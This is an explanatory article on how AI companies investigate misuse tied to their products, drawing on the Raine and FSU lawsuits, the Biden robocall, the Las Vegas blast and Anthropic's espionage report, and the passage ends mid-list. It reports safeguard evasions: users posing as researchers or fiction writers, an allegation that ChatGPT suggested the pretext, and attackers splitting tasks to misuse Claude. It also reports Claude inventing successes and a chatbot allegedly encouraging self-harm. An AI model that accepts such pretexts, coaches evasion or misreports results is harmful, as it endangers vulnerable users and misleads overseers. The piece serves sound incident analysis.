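# How AI companies investigate and respond when their product is tied to viral misuse

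## What counts as misuse, and what an AI company can see and change

AI companies sometimes have to answer for harm that other people cause with their products. They need to find out what happened, limit the damage, decide whom to tell, explain the event publicly and try to prevent a repeat. Misuse here means using an AI product to cause harm or break the product's rules. It doesn't include faults that harm someone during ordinary use. Misuse is viral when it becomes widely known before the company has finished, or even started, investigating it.

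In April 2025 a gunman carried out a mass shooting at Florida State University. A woman later sued OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot, ChatGPT, had encouraged the attack. OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss the case. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argued that it had no way of knowing the gunman's plans and had no obligation to alert anyone. The case raises the questions of whether a chatbot contributed to the harm, whether the user misused it or it went wrong, what OpenAI could see, and what it could have done.

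### What counts as an AI incident

People usually call such an event an AI incident, but those who track these incidents disagree about what counts as one. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition as of July 2025. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) still listed inconsistent definitions as an unsolved problem.

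The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, published its wording in 2024. As the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* gives it, an incident is an event or series of events in which "the development, use or malfunction" of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. Four kinds of harm qualify:

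- injury or damage to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An event counts as an incident only if the harm has happened. If the harm is plausible but hasn't happened, the event is an "AI hazard". For example, someone who posts a working trick for getting dangerous instructions out of a chatbot has created a hazard, and there is an incident once a reader follows the instructions and hurts somebody. The definition covers both use and malfunction, so it doesn't assign fault to either the user or the product.

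The AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported cases, has a broader scope. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. An allegation is enough. A near miss also counts, but only if something outside the AI system prevented the harm. If a bank employee stops a customer from sending money to a scammer who used a cloned voice, that qualifies. If a robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, it usually does not, because the built-in safeguard worked. By the same logic, a chatbot's refusal of a dangerous request is not an incident.

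Editors decide whether a system is "implicated" by asking whether the specific harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without it. Atherton and McGregor warn that the word does not establish that the system was solely responsible, that its developer broke the law or that anyone has proved a defect.

The two bodies' entries on teenage suicides differ in how directly they blame the chatbot. The OECD's *Teenager Dies by Suicide After ChatGPT Provides Harmful Advice* (2026) concerns Luca Walker, a 16-year-old from Hampshire in England who got past ChatGPT's safeguards by claiming that his questions were for research. It states that the chatbot's failure to withhold harmful information "directly contributed to his death". A language model wrote that summary from news articles. The OECD does not verify the articles, and its monitor adds new ones to an event for only four days, so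 an entry mostly reflects press coverage at its peak. The AI Incident Database is more guarded about a similar death in California. Its title, shown in the database's *Report 6892*, is "16-Year-Old Allegedly Received Suicide Method Guidance from ChatGPT Before Death", which places the alleged guidance before the death without claiming that it caused it.

In the first hours of a case, the broader definition is probably more useful to a company, since nobody yet knows whether harm occurred. (Legislators have written narrower definitions for the events that a company must report.) Neither definition specifies how to count incidents. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a failure that recurs across many users is one incident or many. This is a practical problem with viral misuse, because thousands of people may do the same thing in a week. Atherton and McGregor allow a coordinated campaign to count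 as one incident and advise editors not to open a new record for every post or image.

### Misuse, malfunction and security breaches

In May 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held a workshop on responding to AI incidents. Jolanda Kumakaw, a manager in Google's Trust & Safety group, contributed a set of slides titled *Expect the unexpected*. She separated ordinary cybersecurity incidents, such as malware or unauthorised access, from AI incidents, which concern a model's output and logic. She divided AI incidents into those that happen "on" an AI product, such as hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and unsafe outputs, and those that happen "via" one, such as misinformation that somebody generates with Google's image tool Nano Banana.

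Roughly, "on" covers malfunction, where the product fails while someone is using it, and "via" covers misuse, where the product may do exactly what the user wanted but harms someone who never used it. Kumakaw kept a separate category for cyberattacks in which AI multiplies an old threat, such as automated phishing. She also put prompt injection there, in which an attacker feeds a model hostile instructions, often hidden in a web page or an email. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, sorted security cases by whether the AI is the target of an attack or helps the attacker deceive somebody else.

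Atherton and McGregor use similar categories but note that they overlap. When a user talks a chatbot out of a refusal in order to hurt someone, the harmful aim makes it misuse. The user has also exploited a weakness, which looks like a security matter, and the model has produced something its developer trained it to withhold, which is a malfunction.

A lawsuit over a murder plot is even harder to classify. According to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, the suit alleges that ChatGPT fuelled a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then drew up a "personalized plan" to help her murder him. These allegations can be read as a user seeking help with a killing or as a product making a vulnerable person worse.

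When a company labels an incident as misuse or a malfunction, it assigns fault and guides what its staff do next. Staff respond to misuse by looking for accounts to close. Closing one account doesn't fix a malfunction, because other users are exposed to the same behaviour until somebody changes the product.

### The word "misuse" in the Raine case

The California death was Adam Raine's. He died in April 2025 after months of conversation with ChatGPT, and his family sued OpenAI that August. In their complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they called his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices".

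OpenAI filed its answer in San Francisco Superior Court on November 25, 2025. According to Insurance Journal (2025), OpenAI said that the death "was not caused by ChatGPT", that Raine had shown risk factors for self-harm for years before he used the product, and that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. It attributed any harm ChatGPT had caused to Raine's own "misuse" of the product and to unauthorised and unforeseeable use. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and objected that OpenAI was accusing Raine of breaking its terms by using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

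There is evidence for both sides. Raine had reportedly learned to get past some safeguards by saying that he was writing a story, which fits the rule-breaking half of the definition of misuse. But Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reported the allegation that ChatGPT itself had suggested the pretext. If so, it is hard to attribute the evasion to Raine alone. eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that a member of OpenAI's safety team told The New York Times that the company had deliberately trained ChatGPT to continue conversations about suicide while pointing users to helplines, because users find it jarring to be cut off. If that is right, the hundred referrals in OpenAI's defence and the long conversations in the family's complaint would come from the same design decision.

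NIST's slides for the workshop list "encouraging user delusions or self-harm" under malfunction. The list is a working sketch, not a standard, and it classifies a kind of behaviour without judging the Raine case. Still, what the family alleges would fall under malfunction on that list, whereas OpenAI labelled the case misuse.

California product liability law defines misuse narrowly. The state's model jury instruction, reproduced in CLM's *California Product Liability Resources*, requires the defendant to prove that the misuse was "so highly extraordinary that it was not reasonably foreseeable" and should therefore count as the sole cause of the harm. Justia's *CACI No. 1205. Strict Liability* explains that the burden shifts to the defendant only after the plaintiff produces evidence of an injury during intended or reasonably foreseeable use.

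The main question is therefore what OpenAI could foresee. The family alleged that the company's monitoring had flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide by Raine. OpenAI also trains its model for conversations with suicidal users, so it evidently foresaw such users. OpenAI can reply that it foresaw users in distress but not that they would deliberately evade its safeguards. It can also drop the misuse argument and rely on its separate claim that the death had other causes.

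The courts are still some way from an answer. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported that a San Francisco judge had joined 13 suits, including Raine, for coordinated handling. In August the court was still appointing lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). In October eight state attorneys general filed their own suits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) noted that many of their claims resemble earlier ones against Meta.

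OpenAI changed the product before there was a verdict. After the family sued, it announced parental controls and alerts for parents whose teenager may be in distress. A company can add a safeguard without conceding that its absence caused a death, and its investigators don't need to use the litigants' terms. They are better off recording what the user asked, what the product returned and which rules applied, and deciding later how to label the incident.

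### What the company can see

A company that runs an AI product on its own servers can see a lot about its users and what they do with the product. Account records include a name or email address, a sign-up date and any earlier warnings. Prompts and uploaded files show what the user asked for, and stored outputs show what the product returned. Payment details can link an account to a person, and network data, such as internet addresses and device identifiers, can link accounts to one another.

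Companies rely on classifiers, separate programs that label inputs or outputs as likely to break a rule, since nobody reads all of them as they arrive. Sidhu and colleagues describe the usual layers: fast classifiers screen conversations as they happen, slower ones recheck whatever the fast ones flag, and companies periodically review the logs for patterns that both missed. Guidance from Microsoft's security team adds other signals to watch, such as spikes in user reports and unexpected behaviour after a model update.

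These systems miss some problems. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The figure covers production incidents in general, so it is only a loose guide to misuse. Someone also has to act on a flag, which is less likely when there are many alerts.

Some uses leave the company with little or no record:

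- Open-weight models are models whose trained parameters anyone can download. A person who runs one on a private computer sends nothing back to the developer.
- Many customers build their own applications on a developer's model. The developer may see the requests that an application sends but not know who typed them or where the output went. Sidhu and colleagues conclude that no single actor can see every sign of harm.
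- Users delete chats, and some business customers have contracts under which the developer keeps none. Microsoft notes that minimal logging, short retention and anonymised inputs, all good for privacy, also thin out the record that an investigator needs.

Even a complete log does not show what the user did after closing the window. It may not reveal intent either, because someone writing a novel and someone planning a poisoning can type the same question. OpenAI's claim that it could not have known the Florida gunman's plans is partly about this difficulty of inferring intent.

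### What the company can change

A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent or detect harmful use. Companies have five main places to put one.

- Model training. Further training changes how the model tends to respond, including to requests that nobody anticipated. It takes time and can shift other behaviour as well, and it does not reach copies that people have already downloaded.
- The system prompt. This is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Staff can rewrite it quickly, but the model may follow it unevenly and users can sometimes argue their way around it.
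- Classifiers. Besides raising flags, they can block a request before the model answers or an answer before the user sees it. A stricter setting catches more harmful use and also stops more innocent use.
- Product features. The company can switch off a function, limit how often people use it, restrict it to adults or add something new, as OpenAI did with parental controls.
- Account access. Staff can warn, suspend or ban a user. That deals with one person, until the person opens another account.

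Not every company has all five. The developer builds the model and the deployer offers it to users. Often the same firm does both. A deployer that rents another firm's model generally controls its own system prompt, features and accounts, but has to ask the developer to change the model.

### What publicity changes

A company can choose when to speak about misuse that hasn't drawn public attention, but when misuse goes viral, the company may not be the first to know. Microsoft warns that companies without good monitoring may first learn of an incident from social media or customer complaints. By then, reporters are asking what caused it and how many victims there are, before anyone has pulled the logs.

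Publicity also brings imitators. A post that condemns a harmful use often shows how to do it, and sometimes the requests are public and easy to copy, as with the sexualised images that people made with the chatbot Grok on the social network X. The misuse then grows while the company is measuring it. Publicity may also weaken the company's legal position, because under California's test a defendant has to show that the misuse was unforeseeable, which is difficult when it has recently been in the news.

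Outsiders also hold part of the evidence. Victims have screenshots, police may have the user's phone, and the harmful material is often on another company's platform. In the Raine case, the family quoted from the chats in its complaint. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) responded that these were selective portions that "require more context", and the company filed the transcripts under seal. Three weeks later, it added that the family had chosen to keep only a select portion sealed. Both sides in that case had the conversations. If the only evidence is a cropped screenshot from an unknown account and the company has not kept the chat, its staff may be unable to tell whether their product was involved.

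## Finding out whether the product was used and whether it mattered

Even with better evidence than a cropped screenshot, a company has to find out three separate things: whether anyone used its product, who used it, and whether the harm would have happened without it. People call all three attribution, but the evidence for one often doesn't help with the next. For example, a company can prove that somebody typed a question into its chatbot without knowing whether the reply made a difference.

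In some cases, investigators never establish whether the product was used. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) found in *From Incidents to Insights* that most incidents in the AI Incident Database with no known developer or deployer involve deepfakes, which are synthetic images, audio or video that imitate a real person.

### Marks, detectors and logs

Some AI products attach provenance metadata to the files they produce. This is a record of which tool made the file and when, with a digital signature that exposes later tampering. The best-known format comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A valid signature is strong evidence, because a forger would need the signer's secret key. But the record is stored alongside the picture or sound, so a screenshot doesn't include it, and many websites and messaging apps drop it when they copy an upload.

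A watermark is a pattern in the content, such as tiny changes to pixels or a sound wave that people don't notice but a matching detector can find. It usually survives more handling than metadata, though heavy compression or deliberate removal can destroy it, and a short text has little room for one. Neither metadata nor a watermark proves that the product made the harmful part of a file, because somebody may have used an AI tool only to sharpen a genuine photograph.

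A missing watermark is weak evidence that the product wasn't used. The file may come from a different product, or from an open-weight model whose user turned watermarking off. It may also be a screenshot of the suspected product's output that didn't preserve the watermark. If a company announces that it found no watermark, the public learns almost nothing unless the company also explains how often its watermark survives the kind of copying and sharing the file went through.

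Forensic detectors look for unintended traces that a generator leaves in a file. Some only estimate whether the file is synthetic, while others try to identify the product that made it, which is harder. Detectors are popular with journalists because outsiders can run them without the developer's help, but they perform poorly on noisy or compressed files.

The company's own logs are usually better than any of these. Staff can search stored prompts and outputs for a distinctive phrase, or compare a digital fingerprint of the circulating file with those of everything the product returned that week. An ordinary file fingerprint changes if a single pixel does, so they need a type that tolerates resizing and compression. A match on an image or a long, unusual text establishes that the product returned the material, and the company can then say so plainly.

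A log search that finds nothing is harder to interpret than one that finds a match. The screenshot may be fake, since anyone can edit the text of a web page in a browser and capture a conversation that never happened. The conversation may also have been real, but deleted by the user and not kept by the company. Staff can call a screenshot fake with some confidence only if they know which account it supposedly came from and have that account's complete record for the period.

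### How much a detector hit is worth

To show the arithmetic with assumed numbers, suppose a detector names product X as the source of 90% of the fakes X made and 5% of the fakes other products made, and that X makes 20% of all such fakes.

Out of 1,000 fakes, X made 200, and the detector names X for 180 of them. Other products made the remaining 800, and the detector wrongly names X for 40. So it names X 220 times and is right 180 times, which is about 82%. Bayes' rule gives the same result in one line:

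P(X made it | hit) = (0.90 × 0.20) / (0.90 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80) = 0.18 / 0.22 ≈ 0.82

The 20% is the weak point because hardly anyone knows what share of a given kind of fake comes from each product. If X makes only 5% of them, the same detector hit means there is about a 49% chance that X made the file. So nobody can tell from a vendor's advertised "90% accuracy" alone how likely it is that X made a particular file.

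The same calculation applies when the detector does not attribute a file to X. With the first set of numbers, such a file has only a 2.6% chance of coming from X, which suggests that X was not the source. But if a phone line degrades the sound so that the detector recognises just 30% of X's output, it misses 140 of X's 200 fakes and correctly passes over 760 of the others. A file that it does not attribute to X then has a 140 in 900 chance of coming from X, or about 16%, which is only slightly lower than the initial 20%.

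A second detector helps if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. If it is as accurate as the detector assumed at the start, a second hit would raise the chance from 82% to nearly 99%. In practice, detectors trained on similar samples tend to be wrong about the same files, so the true gain is smaller.

### The Biden robocall

On Sunday, January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters there began to get phone calls in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice. The voice urged them to save their votes for November instead of voting on Tuesday. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, later counted 9,581 calls by 7:12 that evening (*Forfeiture Order*, 2024).

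Bloomberg's reporters got a copy of the recording from the state attorney general's office the next day and tried to work out which product had made it. Several detectors flagged it as a deepfake but couldn't identify the technology used (Murphy, Metz and Bergen, 2024). The reporters also tried a classifier that ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning startup, offered for recognising its own output. It gave a 2% likelihood that the recording was made with ElevenLabs' technology.

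Pindrop, a company that detects voice fraud, had more success. Its chief executive described the method in *Pindrop Reveals TTS Engine Behind Biden AI Robocall* (Balasubramaniyan, 2024). Pindrop's team removed silence and noise from the 39-second clip and cut it into 155 quarter-second segments. They reduced the sound to a mathematical "fakeprint", which they compared with those of 122 text-to-speech (TTS) systems. They found a 99% likelihood that the voice came from ElevenLabs "or a TTS system using similar components", so they could not rule out a different product built from related parts.

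Pindrop then ran its cleaned audio through the ElevenLabs classifier and got 84%, up from the 2% the classifier had given for a file of the same call that someone else had prepared. Relying on the first result would have wrongly ruled out ElevenLabs. A moderator on ElevenLabs' public support channel had said that the classifier could detect the company's audio only in the raw file, and Balasubramaniyan agreed. Outsiders had only recordings of the call.

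ElevenLabs learned that same week that Pindrop had linked the recording to its tool. It then traced the user and suspended the account, according to an unnamed person familiar with the matter cited by Murphy and colleagues. Publicly, the company declined to comment on specific incidents. In February, Neowin reported that New Hampshire's attorney general still couldn't confirm that ElevenLabs' tool had made the recording.

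The user, a New Orleans magician named Paul Carpenter, confirmed to NBC News that he had made the audio and provided text messages, call logs and payment records to support his account, according to the NBC story archived in the AI Incident Database. The job had taken him less than 20 minutes and cost $1. In March, when the recording was already known to be AI-generated, the fact-checking site PolitiFact tested four free detectors on it. Tuquero (2024), in *AI-generated audio deepfakes are increasing*, reported that one gave a 69.7% likelihood of AI, one labelled the voice "likely human", one returned only error messages, and the ElevenLabs classifier still gave a likelihood of 2%.

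That September, the FCC found that the creator had used ElevenLabs' software, citing Pindrop's analysis and NBC's reporting but no records from ElevenLabs.

Investigators identified who was behind the calls mostly without help from ElevenLabs. They traced the calls from a phone carrier through two calling firms to Steve Kramer, a political consultant. Emails showed that Kramer had sent Carpenter the script, and Kramer admitted in an interview that he had written it. Kramer's father had paid Carpenter $150. ElevenLabs' account records could have led investigators only to Carpenter, who said he had not distributed the audio.

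Companies often cannot tell from account records who made a request. The records show a registration, a payment card and a connection, but people share logins, steal cards and route their traffic through other countries. Until police have a device or a witness, a company can usually show only that an account registered under a certain name made the request.

Neither the election result nor the legal cases measure how many voters the calls put off. Kramer denied having suppressed turnout and pointed out that Biden won the primary by a wide margin as a write-in candidate (Fortune, 2024), but some voters could still have stayed at home. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million for calling under a misleading caller ID, an offence that doesn't depend on what the voice said. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate, according to *New Hampshire jury acquits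 consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (Ramer, 2025). Kramer could also have made the calls without ElevenLabs, by hiring an impressionist or using one of the other systems on Pindrop's list. The product made the job quick and nearly free, which probably matters more for how many people try such a thing than for whether this one consultant managed it.

### The Las Vegas explosion and the "available elsewhere" argument

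On January 1, 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, an Army Green Beret, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck loaded with explosives just before it blew up outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. Six days later, police announced that he had used ChatGPT, and this was not in dispute. He had asked about explosive targets, the speed of certain rounds of ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2025). Police slides showed other questions, including how to set off explosives with a gunshot, according to a report from The Verge in the AI Incident Database.

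The Star's *Las Vegas Cybertruck suspect used ChatGPT to plan blast, police say* (2025) reported that Sheriff Kevin McMahill said there was "clear evidence" that Livelsberger had used ChatGPT to help plan the attack. McMahill called it the first case he knew of on US soil in which someone had used ChatGPT to help "build a particular device". In the same article, OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had "responded with information already publicly available on the internet" and had given warnings against harmful or illegal activities.

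The two statements are compatible because McMahill was talking about what Livelsberger did, while OpenAI hinted at what he could have done without ChatGPT. OpenAI's implied argument is that the information was public, so he would have found it anyway and the explosion would still have happened.

A product can matter even if the information it gave was already public. Public information can be scattered, badly explained or mixed with errors, and someone who has to find, understand and combine it may give up, run out of time or get it wrong. A commentary in Fortune (2025) accepted that the information came from the internet and was available by other means, but pointed out that ChatGPT makes such material easier to get and more conversational. On that view, the product contributes to the harm through the same ease of use that makes it sell. Warnings don't change this much, since a determined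 person can read them and still use the information.

Some facts support OpenAI's side too. Livelsberger was a trained soldier who had deployed twice to Afghanistan, and anyone can look up whether fireworks are legal in Arizona in a few seconds with a search engine. The answer to that question is very unlikely to have made any difference. The questions about detonation are different, because a chatbot can tailor its reply to one person's plan and take follow-up questions.

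To determine whether ChatGPT made a difference, investigators would need the answers it gave Livelsberger. The police had released his questions, but Fortune noted that the answers were not public. With the answers, investigators could check whether the device followed anything ChatGPT had told him, whether he had already read the same thing elsewhere, and how long he had spent looking. They could still only estimate the probability that ChatGPT mattered, because nobody can rerun the week without it. Experiments that compare people working with and without an AI model wouldn't settle the question either, because they measure an average effect, and Livelsberger's training may have put him far from the average.

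The argument also concerns only information, so it doesn't apply to a claim that a chatbot encouraged someone, such as the one in the lawsuit over the Florida State University shooting.

In its statement, OpenAI was careful to say that ChatGPT's answers contained only public information, which it could check, and not that ChatGPT made no difference, which it could not have checked. Looser wording is common elsewhere. For example, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* lists AI systems that "assisted in planning explosives attacks" among recent harms. "Assisted" can mean that an answer made an attack possible or that it only saved the attacker a little time.

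### Anthropic's espionage report

On November 13, 2025, Anthropic announced that hackers had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to attack roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the operators told the model that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and they split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. The company estimated that AI had carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002.

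Anthropic was well placed to tell whether its product had been used, since the requests had passed through its own servers. It had to infer who the hackers were. In its full report, Anthropic stated the link to China as a fact and gave no evidence for it, while in its shorter announcement it said it assessed the link "with high confidence". A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry said the country does not support hacking.

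Security researchers objected quickly. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces, such as internet addresses or file fingerprints, that let other defenders search their own systems for the same attack. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, published by the University of Melbourne, made the same point and noted that investigators usually include such evidence. A consultant quoted in The Stack couldn't find a single indicator or "attribution hint". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, questioned the motive behind the report, telling a US senator who had taken it seriously that people who wanted "regulatory capture" were manipulating him. Such a motive would be a reason to ask for the evidence, but it wouldn't show that the attribution was wrong.

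Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said the company had given indicators from the hacking campaign to technology firms, research labs and others with which it has sharing agreements, but didn't want to release them publicly. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reported his grounds for attributing the campaign to China. The infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state groups, and the targets fitted the likely aims of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was more he couldn't disclose.

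In December 2025 Logan Graham, who runs the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous capabilities, gave Congress a similar list. In his testimony, printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), he cited the hackers' lunch breaks as well as their working hours, and put more weight on the network they had used to hide their location.

Some of these clues are stronger than others. Several countries share China's time zone, and anyone who wanted to pass for a Chinese official could keep office hours and observe the holidays. Overlapping infrastructure is harder to fake, but outsiders can't inspect it. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, asked why a Chinese state group would choose a closely watched American model when it could use a private one. She suggested that the hackers wanted to be seen. That would fit the attribution, but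 an explanation that comes so easily also makes the attribution harder to test.

The Chinese link is plausible, but outside readers have to rely largely on Anthropic's word. They could rely on it less if the companies that received the indicators, or the authorities Anthropic worked with, published their own assessments. In December, two US senators, Hassan and Ernst, asked the National Cyber Director when Anthropic had notified the government and which agencies were involved in the investigation.

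How much Claude contributed is a separate dispute. Graham offered a "preliminary estimate" that one human operator with Claude had done the work of a ten-person team, and he cited the 80 to 90% figure in support. But that figure is a share of tasks, and it doesn't show how long the same hackers would have needed with the automated tools they already had. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, raised this objection, writing that "we still don't know which tasks were truly accelerated by AI". Beaumont thought the techniques were all off the shelf. Graham largely agreed, telling Congress that the campaign had produced no fundamentally new techniques. He also said that Claude had often invented credentials or successes, which the operators then had to check.

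Anthropic's claim is therefore about speed and scale. The "available elsewhere" argument still applies in another form, because the hackers could have used a different model. Klein said that the hardest part of the system was the human-built framework that directed Claude. A group able to build that framework might have connected it to another model, with some loss of quality that nobody has measured.

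The pace of the requests was Anthropic's main public evidence for automation, and the company at first misstated it. A day after the announcement, it changed "thousands of requests per second" to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". The corrected rate is still too fast for a person at a keyboard, so it still supports the conclusion, but outsiders could not have caught the error without the logs.

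More detail would have let others check the rest. Easterly wanted prompts, code samples and failures. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend that companies keep similar material for investigators: activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools an agent (an AI system that acts by itself over many steps) could use. They note that public incident records usually leave out sensitive items, such as the model's written reasoning. Some of this material would help the next attacker, which is a fair reason to limit who sees it but a weaker reason to withhold it from everyone outside the company's circle of partners.

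### Choosing the words

A company under pressure needs a few fixed phrases, each requiring a minimum level of evidence. Below is one possible scale. Staff should apply it separately to whether the product was used, who used it and what effect it had, because the evidence is rarely equally strong for all three.

| Wording | Evidence it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "Reported" | Someone has made the claim publicly. The company has not checked it yet, and says so. | A chat screenshot from an unknown account |
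| "Consistent with" | Staff have examined the material and it fits, but other explanations fit as well. | A single detector hit, with unknown error rates for that kind of file |
| "Likely" | At least two kinds of evidence agree that would fail for different reasons, and staff have looked for alternatives. | The Chinese link in Anthropic's case, as far as outsiders can judge |
| "Confirmed" | There is a direct record, such as a log match, or the user's own account with documents to support it. | Carpenter's use of ElevenLabs; Livelsberger's use of ChatGPT |

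Investigators can seldom establish more than what effect the product likely had. It is therefore safer for the company to describe what the product returned and what the user did with it than to claim that the product caused the outcome or made no difference. When the evidence must stay private, the company can still say what kind of evidence it is and who else has examined it.

A company can truthfully say "We have no evidence that our product was used" whether it searched complete logs and found nothing or never looked. The statement is informative only if the company also says what staff searched, which dates they covered, and how much of the record still existed.

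## Running the investigation and measuring the scale

A company can describe what it searched only if someone organised the search and saved the records. In rough order, an alert comes in, someone rates how serious it is, and one person takes charge. Staff then preserve the evidence, reconstruct what happened and estimate how often it happened. When misuse is viral, these steps overlap and outsiders may publish an estimate before the company has one.

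Most published guidance on AI incident response is about attacks on AI systems. *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project, lists misuse as an incident type, but its sample playbooks all deal with attacks, such as poisoned training data and prompt injection. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at the NIST workshop in May 2026, described recommendations for misuse and malfunction as something NIST still planned to write. For now, companies have to adapt security procedures, and some parts of those procedures don't suit misuse well.

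### The alert and the severity rating

The earlier figure of 38.3% for incidents reported by people comes from *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which used Microsoft's records from June 2020 to February 2024. In Microsoft's other cloud services, people reported only 13.7% of incidents. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools built for other products. False alarms were also more common in the AI services, at 11.0% against 3.8% in the others.

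These incidents were faults, mostly slow services and failed deployments. For misuse, the share that people report could well be higher, because cloud monitors track measures such as response times and error rates, and a harmful request that succeeds leaves both normal. Misuse can even look like good news. On January 6, 2026, while people were using Grok to undress women in photographs, X's head of product posted that engagement on the site had just reached a record high. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, noted that he did not mention the images.

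Reports from people also take longer to reach the right team. Chen and colleagues found that staff had to reassign many of the AI incidents, probably because customers can describe a symptom but don't know which component caused it. The AI incidents took about 70% longer to mitigate than the others, though this may be partly because the problems were harder.

Next, the company rates the incident's severity. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests considering how bad the harm is, how far it reaches, whether regulators are likely to get involved and how it affects customers. Many software companies call their highest priority "P0", and Kumakaw opened her Google slides with a P0 alert. But Sidhu and colleagues note that there is no standard scale for AI incidents, so one company may assign P0 to an incident that another would treat as routine.

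When an investigation begins, nobody knows how many victims there are, so it makes sense to base the first severity rating on the worst harm that the evidence plausibly supports and on how fast the use is spreading. The company can lower the rating later if the facts allow. A rating based only on confirmed cases can be out of date within hours. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before December 31, 2025, and more than 4.4 million in the nine days that followed, according to Conger and colleagues.

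### Who is in charge

Kumakaw divided the response into four tasks. Coordinating means assembling the teams, leading the strategy and acting as the "single-threaded owner", a technology industry term for a person with no other job for the time being. Communicating means notifying executives and keeping one live document that everyone treats as the authoritative record. Controlling means setting priorities and stepping in where work has stalled. Connecting, the least obvious task, means looking for the same problem in the company's other products, because a request to undress a person that works in one image tool may work in the others.

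A sample matrix from the Coalition for Secure AI makes an incident commander accountable for declaring the incident, taking a model offline and producing the final report, though engineers do most of the work on these tasks. Engineers are also accountable for the technical investigation. Legal staff are accountable for public statements, which communications staff write, and the commander is only consulted.

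This last arrangement is risky when the story is already public. The people who have read the logs should check any statement about what the product did before the company releases it. The matrix also has no column for specialists in child safety or violent threats, who would normally judge the material in a misuse case. The coalition tells companies to tailor the matrix, and those specialists would be a good first addition.

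### From a flag to an investigation

AI companies investigate some misuse one account at a time. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles ChatGPT users who may be planning violence. It first flags material with automated tools, including classifiers, blocklists, reasoning models and hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known harmful files. A trained reviewer then examines the flagged material, the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's earlier behaviour.

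The reviewer can dismiss the flag, decide that the user broke the rules or escalate the case. After a serious violation, OpenAI aims to disable the account immediately, ban the person's other accounts and block new ones. Users can appeal. A small number of cases with signs of serious real-world harm get a deeper investigation, in which staff assess the overall risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases, including decisions about whether to tell the police.

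OpenAI gave no figures for how many flags its reviewers see, how many they dismiss or how long a flag waits for review, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers keep up.

Reviewing accounts one by one works better for a single dangerous user than for a viral trend. For *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) collected 20,000 images that Grok had made around the New Year and found that about 8,500 users had requested them. Many of the requests were harmless, but reviewers checking each account would still have fallen behind as new users joined in. In such cases, investigators also need to examine what the feature lets all users do.

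### Saving what is needed to reproduce an output

Staff should save the evidence before they repair anything. If an engineer rewrites the system prompt without keeping the old version, nobody can test later whether the old version caused the problem. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives another reason to record evidence before interpreting it: an early explanation that suits the company can become the official account before anyone has tested it.

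To reproduce an output, investigators need at least the following, most of which Ezell and colleagues also recommend keeping:

- The exact model version. A product can keep its name while the model behind it changes.
- The system prompt at that moment, plus anything else the product added to the user's message, such as saved memories or the text of a web page.
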